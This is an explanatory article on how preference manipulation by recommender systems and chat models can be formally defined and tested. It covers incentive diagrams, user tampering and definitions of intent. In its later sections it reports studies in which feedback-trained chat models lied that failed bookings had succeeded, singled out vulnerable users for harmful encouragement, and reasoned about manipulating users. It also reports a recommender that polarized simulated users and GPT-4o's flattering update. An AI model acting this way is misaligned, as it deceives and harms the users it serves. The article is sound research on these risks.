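# Formal definitions of preference manipulation and how they could be tested empirically

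## What does it mean to manipulate someone's preferences?

Preference manipulation is influence that changes what a person wants in an objectionable way. Philosophers have not settled what makes influence objectionable, even between two people. Computer scientists now face the question too, because two common kinds of software, recommender systems and chatbots, influence people and learn from how they respond. Recommender systems choose the videos, posts or products each user sees on a platform. Chatbots hold conversations using language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Either kind can manipulate people without being designed to. A company can set an innocent target, such as more viewing time, and training can produce a system that meets it by changing what viewers want.

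A system can change someone's preferences without manipulating them, so the two claims need separate evidence. Preferences also shift for other reasons, such as age, new friends or boredom. The part of a shift that the system caused is the induced shift. Measuring it requires a baseline, such as what the person's preferences would have been with no feed or with posts in chronological order. An induced shift may be welcome, as when a music service gives someone a taste for jazz. Definitions of manipulation disagree about what else must be true for an induced shift to qualify.

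### Preferences and what surrounds them

A preference is a person's ranking or valuation of options. Suppose Ruth drives to work but could take the train. Her preference changes only if she comes to rank the train above the car while knowing the same facts and having both options open, perhaps because she has grown fond of reading on the way. If she switches because she reads that the train has become twenty minutes faster, her belief has changed, but she still values a short commute as she did before. If she sleeps badly and can't face other passengers for one morning, her mood has changed. Her attitude to the rail company, meaning her general favour or disfavour towards it, might improve after a guard helps a lost child, even though she still ranks the car first. If she takes the train because her car is at the garage, but would rather have driven, only her choice has changed.

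The railway's sales records contain only choices, and so does the click data that software learns from. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) distinguishes stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour. It also defines preference more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. Ruth's bad morning would count under that definition. The narrower sense is more useful for studying manipulation because a passing irritation and a lasting change of ranking require different evidence.

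A change in what a user clicks on doesn't by itself show that their preferences have changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that methods for inferring what people value also pick up other factors. A weak chess player can look like someone who is trying to lose. If a user turns down a second breakfast because they have just eaten, the software may infer that they value breakfast less. Carroll, Foote and colleagues therefore use the term "cognitive state" to cover preferences, beliefs and emotions together. They think a full stomach or a new belief should generally not count as a change in what the person values, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate these factors in practice, and they say any attempt involves value judgements.

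### Persuasion, deception, coercion, nudging

Persuasion is influence on beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion works through reasons that the person can assess, and it is the clearest contrast with manipulation. For example, a friend who shows Ruth the new timetable has not manipulated her. But much persuasion offers no reasons. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, which give smokers no new information but do not clearly count as manipulation.

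A deceiver tries to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, because a manipulator can also use true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a flight can tell you about real, recent plane crashes.

Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. The victim can still reason, and the coercer relies on this, since a sensible person will take that option. A search engine that hid results from a user who depended on it would have this kind of power.

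A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them or changing what they cost. For example, changing the default on an organ-donor form can greatly raise registrations, because of inertia and the effort of switching. Defenders call this beneficial. Critics reply that it bypasses the person's deliberation even when the result is good, which is close to what people object to in manipulation. Whether such nudges count as manipulation therefore remains disputed.

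### How a feed and a chat model learn from their users

Three terms from machine learning recur in the formal definitions. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to show or say, given what it has observed. The reward is the number the system is trained to increase. The optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count in training.

In a recommender system, the policy uses a user's history to choose the next item. The reward is usually some measure of engagement, such as clicks or minutes watched. The platform serves items, logs what users do, adjusts the policy towards whatever earned more reward, and repeats. Franklin and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which the software learns a preference and changes what it shows, the new material changes behaviour, and behaviour in turn affects preferences. This mechanism is a reason to expect induced preference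 shifts, but it doesn't show how large they are.

The horizon matters because some kinds of influence take time to increase reward. No recommender can make a person addicted in one step, but one that optimizes over many steps could do so gradually. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a small mathematical model of an adviser that can give up some reward now to build influence over the person it advises. With one choice of parameters, the best strategy never builds influence in sessions of up to 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16.

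Outside observers can also easily misjudge a system's horizon. A recommender that picks one video at a time without planning may still optimize a long-run measure, such as watch time over the whole session. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that such a system ends up with the same policy as one that plans ahead if the platform keeps retraining it on its own results and its predictions are accurate enough. They note that real platforms are messier than the setting in their proof.

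In the standard 2023 recipe, chat models learn in two stages. They first learn to imitate text, which includes examples of people manipulating one another in novels and internet arguments. The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training adjusts the chat model towards answers with high predicted approval. This rewards approval, which can differ from usefulness. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a confident tone may win over raters even when the content is wrong. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), a talk, describes experiments in which a chat model learned to earn a thumbs-up from users. The reward rose, but in rare cases the model behaved harmfully, for example towards a user whose stored notes mentioned a drug addiction.

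### The four features

Carroll, Chan and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation by people and by machines, and identified four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A definition can use any subset of these. For each feature, however, there is a serious argument against requiring it.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, a definition that causal diagrams make precise. A system with this incentive may still not learn to influence people, because it may have too little data or capacity. Systems can also manipulate people without the incentive. A chat model can reproduce a manipulative line from a novel even if it was never rewarded for manipulating anyone, and even a system with random settings could, very improbably, fully manipulate someone. Anyone who cares mainly about what happens to the user may therefore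 leave incentives out of the definition. Incentives still matter for prevention, since Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect that a significant portion of the manipulation systems learn in practice will come from training incentives.

Intent is meant to distinguish a system that reliably acts on such an incentive from one that does so by accident. Calling a behaviour intentional does not imply that the system is conscious or that its designers are less responsible. Under the 2023 paper's working definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Researchers disagree on how to test for this, and several proposals require access to the system's own model of the world, which in a language model is implicit and hard to extract. But leaving intent out seems to make the definition of manipulation too broad. A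 recommender that tries out random items might once do something covert and harmful that also increases its reward, and that single accident would count as manipulation.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. Guilt trips, which Franklin and colleagues bring up, seem to be a counterexample. A son may see exactly what his mother is doing when she sighs about her empty house, and book the ticket anyway. She has given him no new reason to come and has not closed off his other options, so neither "persuasion" nor "coercion" fits, while "manipulation" fits rather well. It is also unclear whether the person has to be unaware of the ranking rule, the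 training process, or the fact that any system is operating. Hardly anyone understands how a feed ranks posts, and if that sort of ignorance is enough, nearly every feed is covert.

Most people care about manipulation because it can be harmful, but defining it by harm requires someone to decide which changes are harmful. There is no neutral judge for changes in political views or in how people spend their evenings. Some researchers avoid this problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Under that definition, a tutoring program that orders exercises so that pupils learn more mathematics counts as manipulative, even when the pupils asked for it.

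The definition of manipulation affects what a law covers. Franklin and colleagues adopt a definition under which a system manipulates if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly, whether or not this causes harm. They were commenting on the European Parliament's June 2023 amendments to the AI Act, which required actual or likely significant harm and covered only distortions of behaviour. They objected that a system could distort a preference today and affect behaviour much later, which such a rule would not cover.

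### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a deliberately tiny example that makes the disagreements easier to see. At each step a system either exposes a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which one can picture as videos in his feed, or does nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original state. Bob values the same video very differently in the two states:

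| | System shows a conspiracy video | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Value by Bob's original preferences | −100 | 0 |
| Value by Bob's preferences as a believer | +100 | 0 |
| Bob's state at the next step | believer | original |

The zeros are an assumption that simplifies the arithmetic. They are consistent with the paper's result that exposure becomes worthwhile from the third step if we add up the valuations Bob holds at each step. The first video counts as −100 because Bob still has his original preferences when it arrives.

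Each row is a judgement about all situations, including those in which Bob has changed his mind. With his original preferences, Bob wants the system never to show him such videos, even if he becomes a believer, whereas as a believer he wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both rows, and the numbers don't determine which row should count.

One could object that Bob's problem is his beliefs. He has come to believe false things about the world, and if someone corrected them, he might stop wanting the videos. That is a fair point about a real person in Bob's position. The title of a 2026 paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, refers to belief, and whether the people convinced also come to want more of the same is a separate question. In the example, the numbers represent how Bob would rate every possible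 step if asked in each state, so they reflect the change in his valuation whatever caused it.

Formal definitions of preference manipulation depend on three questions about Bob. The first is what the system gains by turning him into a believer, which has to be inferred from its reward, its time horizon and its behavior. The second is what Bob would have wanted if the system had left him alone. Answering it requires a baseline and a decision about which version of Bob should judge the outcome. The third is whether Bob still governs himself, meaning that he could notice the influence, weigh it, and on reflection endorse both what he now wants and how he came to want it. The answers can conflict. For example, a feed that converts Bob through a random error may gain nothing from it, yet leave him wanting things he would never otherwise have wanted.

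## When does a system gain by changing what its users want?

Whether a system gains by turning Bob into a believer depends on how its reward is connected to his opinions. The causal-influence account's main tool for showing that connection is the causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the system's decision, its reward, and whatever else matters in between. An arrow into the decision means the system can use that information, and any other arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The account assumes the system is good enough at its task to find whatever raises its reward, so an analyst can work from the reward and the system's surroundings without looking inside the software.

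### Drawing the diagram for a feed

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a causal diagram of a feed that picks posts to get clicks. The decision is which posts to show, and the reward is clicks. An arrow runs from posts to clicks because some posts attract more clicks than others. The system estimates users' original opinions and uses the estimate to choose posts. After reading, users have influenced opinions, which depend on their original opinions and on what they read. The last arrow runs from influenced opinions to clicks, because people click according to what they think by then. The paper labels the node "opinions", but it can equally stand for preferences.

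```
original opinions   → posts to show (via an estimate)
original opinions   → influenced opinions
posts to show       → influenced opinions
posts to show       → clicks
influenced opinions → clicks
```

To calculate anything, an analyst must also say how strongly each node depends on the ones pointing to it. Suppose Bob's platform chooses between two playlists of ten videos, with click numbers made up for illustration:

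| Playlist | Clicks if Bob keeps his original opinions | Clicks with the opinions the playlist gives him |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 5 | 5 |
| Conspiracy | 3 | 8 |

The conspiracy playlist converts Bob partway through, and after that he clicks on nearly everything, so a system that maximizes clicks will choose that playlist. If Bob got the same playlist but had the opinions that the gardening playlist would have left him with, he would click on 3 videos instead of 8. This difference means the system has an instrumental control incentive on his opinions.

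In general, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward and $\mathrm{pa}$ is what the system observes when it decides. $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have had under decision $d$, so the left-hand side is the expected reward if the system kept its actual decision but $X$ took the value $X_d$.

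The definition is slightly broader than its name suggests, because the two sides only have to differ. Suppose the most popular playlist leaves Bob a little tired of its subject, and the platform gets one fewer click as a result. The incentive is present because Bob's opinions still affect the reward, even though the platform loses from the change it causes. Showing that a system gains from a particular shift also requires checking that the shift raises the reward.

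The graphical test needs no numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if the arrows lead from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. Influenced opinions meet this condition, since posts affect them and they affect clicks. Original opinions don't, because the feed can't change them, even though the platform might get more clicks if its users arrived angrier. An earlier definition did count variables like this. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that that definition gave a chess program an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation even if the program had no way to bring it about.

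The proof shows what the test can establish. If there is no path, then either the decision can't affect the variable or the variable can't affect the reward, so swapping in a different value changes nothing, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which each node on it copies the one before and every other node is zero. The system can then earn a reward of 1 only by sending a 1 through the variable. This proves that some system with that diagram has the incentive, but to show that a given feed has it, an analyst needs numbers like those in Bob's table.

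The same diagram applies to a chat model that learns from thumbs-up ratings. The model's reply affects the user's state of mind, which affects the rating, so the same incentive is possible.

### Incentives and side effects

Suppose an advertiser pays the platform a fixed fee for each playlist the platform shows, with a higher fee for the conspiracy playlist. Bob's opinions no longer affect the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive. The best policy still shows him the conspiracy videos, which will predictably convert him.

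Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes a broader concept for such cases, the impact incentive. It covers every variable with an instrumental control incentive, plus those that optimal behaviour predictably affects as a side effect. Carey also shows that the path test for instrumental control incentives applies to intent, under one formal definition in which an agent intends an outcome if bringing it about is part of what makes its policy optimal.

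Someone who thinks manipulation requires a purpose will prefer the narrower concept. The broader one suits someone mainly concerned about Bob, since he ends up a believer whether the platform earns clicks or fees. But the broader concept covers even a news site that only set out to sell good reporting. If its readers predictably become more interested in politics, the site has an impact incentive on their interests.

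### User tampering

Feeds make many recommendations in a row, and one recommendation can increase the system's later reward by changing how the user responds to the next ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply causal influence diagrams to recommenders that learn by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over time. They call it "user tampering" when such a system manipulates users' opinions through its suggestions to increase long-term engagement.

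The analysis starts from the model that engineers usually write down. The system's state is a record of how users responded to recent recommendations, such as clicks on each category of article over the last hour, six hours and day. The system recommends something, the record changes, and the reward depends on the record. A diagram of this model contains recommendations, records and rewards, but no user whose opinions could change.

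Kasirzadeh and Evans show what is missing with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics. The other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but if the system now recommends an article on federal politics, the first student is more likely to click. Something outside the record therefore affects what goes into it next. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a node for the user's hidden interests at each step, with an arrow from each recommendation to the interests that follow, because what people read can change what interests them. This creates a new path:

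recommendation → later interests → later click record → reward

Designers want the system to earn reward by recommending things people already like, which corresponds to a path that skips users' hidden interests. The longer path runs through those interests and lets the system earn reward by changing what people like. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing those interests, so their definition requires a gain as well as a path.

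They also define a recommender as "exploiting" user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. They report a simulated recommender that does this. Taken literally, the definition covers some behaviour that nobody would call manipulation. For example, a music service might space out your favourite song so that you don't get sick of it. In a world where nobody got sick of songs, the same training would have produced a service that played it more often, so the service that spaces it out counts as exploiting user tampering.

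Researchers had already proposed remedies for a similar problem, reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its own performance is scored. In the usual model, the system has an estimate of the scoring rule its designers intended, and its actions can distort that estimate. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that three of these remedies fail for feeds because they assume that the hidden facts behind the score do not affect the next state of the world. In a feed, those facts are the user's interests, which affect the next click record. Designers could remove that connection only by omitting from the record any sign of whether recommendations succeeded, and then the system would have nothing to learn from.

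The user's interests also differ from an intended scoring rule because the system's actions change them. A rule such as "one point per click" can stay the same while the system changes the user who clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore describe user tampering as interference with how the environment changes rather than with the reward function.

A fourth, more promising remedy, suggested by Everitt and colleagues, is to reward a feed for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. Changing those opinions then brings no reward. The predictions must exclude the effects of earlier posts, which designers might ensure by training the model on posts offered one at a time. Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that nobody yet knows how to make such a model detailed enough, or how to update it for changes that would have happened anyway. If you became interested in politics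 on your own, the system might keep showing you posts that suited your old interests.

### Removing preferences from the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop this remedy into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call users' preferences a "delicate" state, meaning a part of the world for which it is hard to specify a reward and which deliberate action can easily damage. They don't try to write a better reward for preferences, because someone would then have to decide which preferences users ought to have. But they let the system try to influence users' loyalty to a platform, because a platform may reasonably earn loyalty through good service.

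The designer trains the system to maximize only those effects on reward that don't pass through the delicate state, which here is the user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective. For each possible action, the calculation replaces the preferences that the action would produce with those the user would have had under some default behaviour. The designer has to choose that default, which could be a trusted policy, a rule for how preferences normally drift, or the user's current preferences.

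Suppose the gardening playlist is the default in Bob's example, so the system evaluates both playlists using his original opinions. In the first column of the table, gardening gets 5 clicks and conspiracy gets 3, so the system chooses gardening. Bob's opinions don't change, and the platform gets three fewer clicks than it could have.

Now suppose the conspiracy videos have such lurid thumbnails that Bob would click on 6 of them even with his original opinions. The path-specific objective favours the conspiracy playlist by 6 to 5, and Bob becomes a believer. The system gained nothing in training from his conversion, because the diagram that defines its objective has no arrow from the posts to his opinions. But the videos still convert him in the real world, just as they did before.

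Farquhar and colleagues want the system to respond when preferences change for reasons other than its own influence. In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route and gets 1. If the person has already fallen into the river by accident, this second agent takes the short route. Similarly, a feed could respond when you become interested in politics on your own, which partly answers the objection about outdated models of users.

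This flexibility has a drawback for Bob. Once the lurid thumbnails have converted him, the next decision starts from his new opinions, which make the conspiracy playlist look even better. A series of side effects could therefore take him far from his original views without the system ever having an incentive to move him.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated feed where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The simulation shows that preferences can keep moving after designers remove the incentive to change them, but it can't show how real users respond, because its programmers built the drift in.

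The method therefore protects users only if their preferences are "stable", meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people encounter influences from many directions. They add that this could fail if the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalize them. A single example can show that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a state is stable.

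Designers also need to estimate what would happen if recommendations changed everything except preferences. Experiments can't determine this beyond a single step without further assumptions, so designers have to use simulations or approximations.

### Can incentives define manipulation?

A system can manipulate people without having an incentive to, like the chat model that repeats a line from a novel. A system that does have an incentive to influence people may not learn to act on it, and if it does, the influence may be welcome. For example, a language app may earn more when its pupils renew their subscriptions. Its lessons can make them love French, and pupils who love French renew. This path has the same shape as the one through Bob's opinions, but the diagram doesn't show whether the pupils know what the app is doing or would approve of it.

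The path test also treats strong and weak incentives alike. A feed that could double its clicks by changing people's politics gets the same result as one that could gain only one extra click per million. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't be used to compare the strength of incentives.

The result depends on what the analyst includes in the diagram. The engineers' model of a recommender has no node for the user's interests, and so no incentive to influence them. If the analyst adds that node, as Kasirzadeh and Evans do, the same recommender can have such an incentive. They have good reasons for adding it, but those reasons come from knowledge about people, which the path test can't supply.

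A designer who wants to protect preferences also has to decide how to distinguish them from beliefs. If the designer protects only Bob's preferences, the system could still gain by persuading him that a secret group controls the weather, which would change what he watches. If the designer protects his beliefs as well, the system no longer gains by telling people useful truths. A travel app that earns money from bookings would get no credit for telling Ruth that her train is now twenty minutes faster, because its objective would be calculated as if she had never found out. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, which is harmless in a general warning about engagement, but a designer building the system has to choose which of these to protect.

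Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for it, so even a well-chosen boundary can fail. Suppose the designer protects Bob's preferences but treats his channel subscriptions as ordinary data. In the platform's logs, viewers of the conspiracy playlist change their tastes and subscribe to conspiracy channels at the same time. A program that learns from those logs may attribute all the later clicks to the subscriptions. It will then choose videos that win subscriptions, which are the same videos that change viewers' tastes.

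Defenders of the account can reply that it lets designers check a system before anyone uses it. The path test requires only a description of the reward and of what the system can affect, whereas a company can find out whether a feed has changed its users only after exposing them to it. Everitt and colleagues add that many of the arrows follow from design choices, so engineers often know them already. The test should also become a better guide as systems improve, because more capable systems are more likely to find whatever raises their reward.

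This is a good argument for using the test to compare designs. For instance, it can show that a path present when a system is rewarded for real clicks disappears when the system is rewarded for clicks predicted by a model of the original user. The test is much less useful for telling existing feeds apart. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that practically all the leading recommenders based on reinforcement learning can learn user tampering, so we learn little about how one of them behaves from finding that it has the incentive.

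### The verdict on Bob

In the original example, where Bob values the videos differently before and after his conversion, whether the system gains by converting him depends on how the designers define the reward. If they add up the valuations Bob holds at each step, changing his opinions changes the reward, and the system gains by converting him over a long enough run. If they always use his original valuations, converting him brings no gain and the best policy is to leave him alone. If they reward clicks, his valuations don't affect the reward, so the system has the same incentive to convert him whether he would be glad of the change or horrified by it.

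## How can one tell whether a system acts on that incentive?

A feed rewarded for clicks can have an incentive to convert Bob and still convert him only by accident, or never. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates three conditions. An incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. A feed that learns only from the next click may never learn to convert Bob, so its incentive to do so is present but hidden. Several definitions call the step from having an incentive to pursuing it "intent".

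### Intent as the reason for a choice

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intent for agents that maximize expected utility. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to do better. Applying this definition requires the agent's utility function and the probabilities it assigns to different causal models of the world.

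Intending an outcome is more complicated. Roughly, the agent would not have acted as it did if the action had made no difference to the outcome. To check this, hold the outcome at the value the action would produce, let the agent choose again, and see whether some alternative is now at least as good. An agent that does $a$ intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a set $O$ for which some alternative $a'$ satisfies

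$$\mathrm{EU}(a) \le \mathrm{EU}(a' \text{ with } O \text{ held at } O_a)$$

and no smaller part of $O$ satisfies the same condition. EU is expected utility, and $O_a$ is the value $O$ takes under $a$. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys a neighbour's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would leave the garage alone. If the car were doomed anyway, he would still light the fire. He therefore intended the payout but not the loss of the car.

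The answer depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay. The effects a feed counts as intending likewise depend on whether the analyst compares it with an empty screen or with another playlist.

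An agent intends a particular outcome only if it also considers that outcome possible and ranks no other possible outcome higher. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows that this condition misidentifies what recommenders intend. Suppose a system earns most when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot cause this to happen. The condition implies that the system intends the viewing during sleep and not the viewing it causes. Ward and colleagues instead ask which outcomes, in which circumstances, gave the agent its reason for choosing a policy.

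Their definition still holds the outcome fixed, which leads to a strange result in Bob's case. A platform that maximizes clicks chose the conspiracy playlist because it converts him and so gets 8 clicks, against 5 for gardening. Without the conversion, the conspiracy playlist would have gotten only 3. Now suppose Bob were going to become a believer anyway. A believer might click on only 2 gardening videos, so the platform would still choose the conspiracy playlist, and converting him would not count as intended. This happens because the videos that convert Bob are also the ones he wants afterwards. The definition works better for a feed that chooses video by video. Suppose such a feed shows conspiracy videos all morning, even though they get fewer clicks than other videos would, in order to get more clicks in the afternoon. If Bob were certain to convert by noon anyway, the feed should drop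 the morning videos, so converting him would count as intended.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at the result. The aim can be implicit, which means only that the agent had an alternative it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this by pointing out that courts cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. Someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly claim not to have aimed at harm.

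This definition is much stricter on platforms. Suppose a feed shows Bob conspiracy videos to earn an advertising fee, predicts that they will convert him, and could have shown him gardening videos instead. Taken literally, Ashton's conditions make the conversion intended, while Ward and colleagues would call it a side effect. Criminal law puts near-certain side effects in a separate category called oblique intent, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds this category to formal definitions because a narrow definition of intent can excuse unacceptable outcomes as unintended.

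### Changing the effects of the system's actions

All these definitions refer to what the agent foresees or values, which is hard to determine for a trained network. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests testing for goal-directed influence by checking whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper defines a system that would adapt in this way as an agent. A mouse that has learned to go right for cheese fits the definition because it will learn to go left if the cheese moves, whereas a rock blocking a pipe does not, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

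A tester has to change how people respond to the system and then retrain it, so that it can learn about the change. Most trained recommenders have a fixed policy and would otherwise behave as before. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as part of the agent.

The test can give a different result from an incentive diagram. One remedy from the previous section rewards a feed for the clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinions, which removes the path through influenced opinions. But engineers might build that model from ordinary logs, which record how people clicked after recommendations had already changed them. If people had reacted differently to those recommendations, the model would be different, and so would the feed's choices. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a feed may still influence users in a goal-directed way. They trust the diagrams only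 where the relationships the analyst treats as fixed, such as the predictive model, do not depend on one another.

Some systems adapt to information in their input without retraining. Ward and colleagues use this to test chat models without examining their internals. They state in the prompt that an outcome is already certain and check whether the reply changes. In one example, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first reply to get the user medical attention.

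Another example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Because the reply changed, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. A prompt that describes a user as impossible to persuade could mislead in the same way, by alerting the model that persuasion is the issue.

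Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with their belief-based definition if the system responds optimally to every change and switches policies only for a strict gain. They think GPT-4 arguably comes close to optimal, but acknowledge that it is unclear how well this description fits language models. For systems that come close, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, show that an observer can reconstruct an approximate version of the agent's causal model from how its policy changes. In small simulated problems, they recovered the causal structure with high accuracy even when the agents made fairly large errors. An observer can therefore learn about a system's beliefs without inspecting its internals, but only by changing its environment in many ways.

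### Training experiments with simulated users

Three experiments from before 2025 tested whether systems learn to influence users. All the users were simulated, so the experiments show what training can produce but not how people react.

Krueger and colleagues asked whether the training method alone could reveal a hidden incentive. In one test, a system repeatedly chooses between two actions. "Defecting" gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A system that optimizes only its current reward should always defect, and under ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many systems now failed the test by giving up immediate reward for later reward, although the reward was unchanged. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value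 of each action, failed in three of five runs even without population-based training.

They then simulated a news site on which each article increases readers' interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see return more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate click predictions and faster, larger drift in readers' interests. At equal accuracy, it also produced more drift, though only among systems more than 60% accurate. The programmers had built drift into the simulation, but the comparison still shows that a change of training method can increase it, which an auditor who knows only a feed's reward could miss.

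A 2023 simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans shows a strategy more clearly. A Q-learning recommender recommended 30 posts to each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Of the five types of user, the "strong left" type began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans included this effect because some studies of social media had found it.

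The researchers evaluated the trained system over 10,000 sessions with each type of user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing posts, which those users rarely clicked on, and in the second half it mostly recommended left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not become polarized in this way, and the system recommended the posts they already preferred.

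The second quarter is hard to explain except by its effect on later clicks. However, Kasirzadeh and Evans did not report the comparison their definition requires, which is to train the same system where recommendations cannot change preferences. Kenton and colleagues propose the same test, and it is easy to run in a simulation. The gain from polarizing users was also small. A crude rule that recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with the best source earned similar rewards, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarizing strategy.

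Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied chat models instead of feeds. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, the software always failed but users could not see this, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

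In the therapy task, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% would, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) did not distinguish this model from the original.

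Some of these results are evidence of goal-directed behaviour. The researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the chat model learned to avoid bad ratings another way, by talking users out of booking. For example, it raised doubts about the weather at their destination.

The goal, however, was a good rating, which the model could get without changing anyone's preferences. The therapy conversations lasted a single exchange, and the users arrived already wanting encouragement. The advice task comes closer to preference manipulation, because its users were undecided and the model learned to push them towards harmful actions that would improve its later ratings. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic, since the simulated users always had a good experience after taking the harmful action.

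They also let one of the therapy models write out its reasoning before it replied, and it often proposed manipulating users, supposedly for their own good. These proposals are weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Training had also distorted the reasoning, which consistently justified whatever had earned high ratings, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. A harmless explanation from such a model would be equally weak evidence that it did not intend to manipulate.

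### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, user ratings helped to shape the behaviour of a chat model with real users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

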